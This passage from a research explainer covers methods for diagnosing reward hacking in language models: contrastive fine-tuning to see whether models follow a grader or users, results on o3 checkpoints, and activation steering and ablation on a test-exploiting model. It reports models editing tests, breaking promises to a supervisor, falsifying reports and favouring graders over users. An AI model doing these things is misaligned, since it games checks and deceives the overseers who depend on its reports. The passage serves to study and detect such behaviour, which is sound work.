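The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the users, and about zero if it ignores both. Comprehensions and loops come up equally often in both copies' texts, so any general effect of this exposure should mostly cancel out.

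Each preference takes about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens, so each copy trains on about 20 million tokens, with the amount of text matched between the two sides. Besides users, the researchers set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against the fictional law, which serves as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. They also used two other style choices: whether code uses single or double quotation marks, and whether a program catches errors or stops when one occurs.

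A share that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore convert shares to log-odds first:

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln( R / (1 − R) ),

and R₁ and R₂ are the two shares in the gap.

### Models with a known target

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users and the leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the target it was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the comprehension gap against users was 81 points.

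On the three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had leaned further that way, so the method detected the direction of the change but would have identified the wrong target. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible. Even so, how the gap differs between two models seems more trustworthy than one model's gap alone.

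These versions had learned their targets from a fairly small set of examples, and perhaps only superficially. A harder test uses two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning, both of which had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. Averaged over the three rival parties, the shift towards the grader was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. These figures are for comprehensions on the short Python tasks, where the other two style choices showed the same trend. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit tests.

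### Late and early checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tunes, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks combined, the estimated probability that the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints rounds to 100% against all three other parties. The gaps among those three changed much less, although the one between users and the fictional law probably grew too. The grader's increase was uneven across tasks, and on coding tasks built around an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that it had gained on users was only 17%.

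Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of style. In this task, the model needs administrator rights to finish its work, and gets them only by promising a supervisor not to use an editing tool that the work requires. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
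|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gaps are about 0.7 and 4.2 in log-odds. The contrast between the checkpoints was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, perhaps because all of them discuss honesty. The honesty experiment also has no pairing without the grader, so it is harder than in the style experiment to rule out that the late checkpoint simply responds more to whatever it has learned from documents.

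Better recall could also explain part of the growth. On the ten task sets added for the o3 checkpoints, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims in about 11% of its longest pieces of reasoning, compared with 1% for the early one. When the researchers kept only solutions whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the overall gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's solutions on each of those ten sets, so the check uses few examples.

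### The test also trains the model

Each reported rate comes from one fine-tune, so it doesn't show how much a repeat would differ. To find out, Højmark and colleagues trained one setting five times on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with a different sample of documents each time. The final share of comprehensions ranged from 82% to 86%, a small spread compared with gaps of 30 to 60 points. However, any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents, and the experiment used an earlier training recipe, so independent repeats would probably vary more.

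A more basic problem is that the conclusion is about the original model, but the behaviour comes from copies with 20 million tokens of extra training. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated prompts. The extra training seems to matter. The gpt-oss-120b reward hacker had learned to edit test files, but after the document training it did so in 2% of cases, no more than the ordinary model. It still passed an impossible test more often than the ordinary model (39% against 16%), so it was still hacking, but in a different way.

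A gap of zero is also hard to interpret. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, and on some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had learned. Asking the model directly what each party prefers only partly solves this. The version trained to please the leadership correctly recalled the fictional law's preference in 27% of answers after contrastive training, but in all answers after training on the law's documents alone. The model could evidently learn the law's preference, but the competing preference interfered with its answers.

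A future model might also recognise the implanted belief as a test. In a scan of about 80,000 solutions, Højmark and colleagues found one in which the model wrote that the learned information might be a red herring. The scan could only find doubts that the models wrote down.

The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, which limits how far it generalises. A large gap also doesn't identify the model's motive. A schemer would follow the grader too. The AI that Redwood Research describes as wanting to be deployed regardless of reward might do the same if it believed that pleasing graders led to deployment.

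### Add or remove a direction

Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. Ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction. If h is the list of activations and v the direction, then

steering: h′ = h + α · v / ‖v‖

ablation: h′ = h − ( v·h / ‖v‖² ) · v,

where α sets the strength of the steering. For h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1), v·h is 4 and ‖v‖² is 2, so ablation gives (3, 1) − 2·(1, 1) = (1, −1). The result is at right angles to v, and a probe that reads along v now gets zero for every input.

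Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, and ablation shows whether the behaviour depends on that direction. An effect from steering is weaker evidence than one from ablation that the model normally uses the direction, because a strong enough push can put the model into a state it never reaches on its own.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, applied both to a model as it learned to hack. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with incomplete tests that had three loopholes, one of which was to return an object that counts as equal to anything. They tracked three components of the ability to exploit such tests: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the incomplete tests will accept it, and explaining how a program could pass them without solving the task. These appeared in the model's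 answers to direct questions after about 27, 47 and 103 training steps, respectively. Sustained hacking began at about step 164.

To find a direction for each component, they gave a late checkpoint finished programs, asked it a question about each one, and recorded the activations just before it answered. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The direction was the average activation for answers scoring at least 4, minus the average for those scoring at most 1. On new examples, the directions ranked a high-scoring case above a low-scoring one 85% to 90% of the time.

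Removing all three directions together reduced the rate of hacking by 26 percentage points, and adding them increased it. Programming accuracy without the flawed tests fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing a random direction, a direction computed from shuffled labels, or one associated with coding success reduced hacking less. Removing the coding-success direction also lowered accuracy much more, to 0.44.

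This is fairly strong evidence that the hacking depended on information along the three directions, though it is less clear whether that information was specific to hacking. Ablation also reduced the number of programs that passed the incomplete tests but only partly solved the task, and more programs failed outright. It may have made the model worse at anticipating the tests, whether or not the model was hacking. Beigi and colleagues therefore describe the directions as causally involved and don't present ablation as a way to prevent hacking without side effects.

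The same study shows why asking a model about an exploit is a poor substitute for an intervention. At step 180, the researchers replaced the incomplete tests with complete ones and continued training, and hacking fell from 40% to 3%. Yet when asked directly, the model still gave all three components for about 73% of a fixed set of hacked programs, almost the same share as before. Anyone relying on that score would have wrongly concluded that the model was still actively hacking. When the researchers restored the incomplete tests, sustained hacking resumed within 22 steps, so the unused knowledge still mattered for the model's later behavior.

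### Controls, damage and backup routes

Steering with a random direction is a natural control, but it can also change a model's outputs. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering with a probe direction raised or lowered the share of outputs classed as social. At one strength, a random direction alone lowered that share by 6.6 points. Compared with the random direction, the probe raised the share by 23.7 points or lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the same outputs show a rise of about 17 points or a fall of about 24, so whether the share looks easier to raise or to lower depends on the baseline. The experiment used only one random direction, and testing several would show how much their effects vary.

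For ablation, a random direction is usually too weak a control. If activations consist of 5,000 numbers, a random direction holds on average 1/5,000 of their squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Removing the tested direction will easily have a larger effect, even if that direction is irrelevant to the strategy. A fairer control removes a direction that holds about as much of the squared length as the tested one, as a direction for coding success might.

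Interventions can also just damage the model. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), steering with random directions lowered average accuracy over 11 tasks by 8 to 33 points, depending on the model and the target task. Such damage would also reduce copying, so it helps to measure accuracy on problems without an ID and to predict which answer the intervention should produce. For example, one can take the activations that represent the ID's number from a prompt where it is 18 and insert them into a prompt where it is 15. If the model copies, it should answer 18, which random damage would hardly ever produce.

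If ablating a direction has no effect, the model may not use that direction, or it may have a backup route. Suppose a copier represents the ID's number in two places, and either is enough for copying. Removing either one alone leaves the copying intact, so two separate tests would both wrongly suggest that the number doesn't matter. Only removing both would stop the copying.

A backup can also be a different strategy. The rats with a silenced caudate nucleus stopped repeating their turn and went to the familiar place instead. A copier might likewise solve the problem once it can't read the ID. If the IDs were correct, its accuracy would stay the same and the ablation would seem to have failed, so the test needs wrong IDs.

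The ablation didn't remove all the hacking in Beigi and colleagues' model. The model's hack rate was about 65% by the end of training, and if the ablation started from there, roughly 39% remained. The remaining hacks could have used other routes, or the three directions may have captured only part of what the model used. Beigi and colleagues don't claim to have found the only mechanism. Further training can also open new routes. When they blocked two of the three loopholes and continued training, 85% to 91% of the hacks used the third.

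### An invented case from start to finish

This example and its numbers are invented. A team fine-tunes one base model 20 times on maths problems whose IDs contain the answer, changing only the random seed. Every run earns the reward on 95% to 96% of problems. The team lists two possible strategies, solving the problem and copying the answer from the ID, and adopts the thresholds of 80% and 5% for the share of answers that match a wrong ID.

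The distances between the runs' weights form no clear groups, but the runs could still use different strategies. The team then records activations on 500 problems with wrong IDs, at a layer chosen in advance, and k-means divides the runs into groups of 13 and 7. These groups are tighter than those found in any of 99 sets of artificial runs with no real groups, and they persist when the team leaves out some runs. The team now knows that the runs differ, but the difference could be in how they lay out their answers rather than in their strategies.

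On 1,000 new problems with wrong IDs, the 13 runs answer with the ID's number 1% to 4% of the time, and the 7 runs do so 88% to 95% of the time. There are 77,520 ways to choose 7 runs out of 20, so a match this exact is very unlikely to be luck. Both groups still get about 95% of answers right when the ID has an unfamiliar format but the right number, so the strange appearance of the test problems doesn't explain the result.

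The team uses separate problems to find the directions that carry the ID's number. It predicts that ablating these directions will at least halve the copying in the 7 runs and change the accuracy of the 13 runs by no more than 2 points. After the ablation, the 7 runs on average follow the wrong ID on 11% of problems, down from 92%, and solve 38% correctly. The accuracy of the 13 runs falls from 95% to 94%. Removing 20 control directions of similar size, one at a time, leaves the copying rate between 85% and 93%.

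These results are evidence that the models use two strategies. They also suggest that the copiers could solve some problems all along. Seven of the 20 runs learned to copy, so the estimated share of runs that do is 35% (95% confidence interval about 15% to 59%).

The same two clusters could have led to other verdicts:

| Wrong ID followed by the 13 runs | Wrong ID followed by the 7 runs | Effect of removing the ID directions | Verdict |
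|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 4% | 88% to 95% | Copying falls sharply in the 7 runs, and controls do little | Two strategies, with a likely internal cause |
| 1% to 4% | 88% to 95% | Copying stays near 90% | Two strategies, but no verdict on the internal cause |
| 1% to 4% | 1% to 4% | Accuracy hardly changes in either group | One strategy: solving |
| 88% to 95% | 88% to 95% | Copying falls sharply in both groups | One strategy: copying |
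| 20% to 70% | 20% to 70% | Copying falls by varying amounts | No verdict on whole runs |
| Few answers are correct or match the ID | Few answers are correct or match the ID | Controls do as much damage | No verdict |

If an ablation fails, the hint test's result still stands, because the test with wrong IDs has already shown what the model relies on. The team just hasn't found where the copying happens. If both groups solve the problems, the clusters might reflect two ways of solving them, and the team would need a separate prediction and test to check that. Runs that follow the ID on 20% to 70% of problems probably mix copying and solving, so the team would have to classify their answers one by one.

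None of this shows why the seven runs copy. To find out, the team could fine-tune two versions of each, 14 in all. One version would learn from documents that the grader rewards answers that match the ID while users want independent solutions, and the other would learn the reverse. If copying drops from 92% to 30% when the models believe the grader rewards independent solutions, it depends largely on beliefs about reward. If copying stays near 92% in both versions, it may be a fixed habit, or the models may not have recalled the documents while doing maths.
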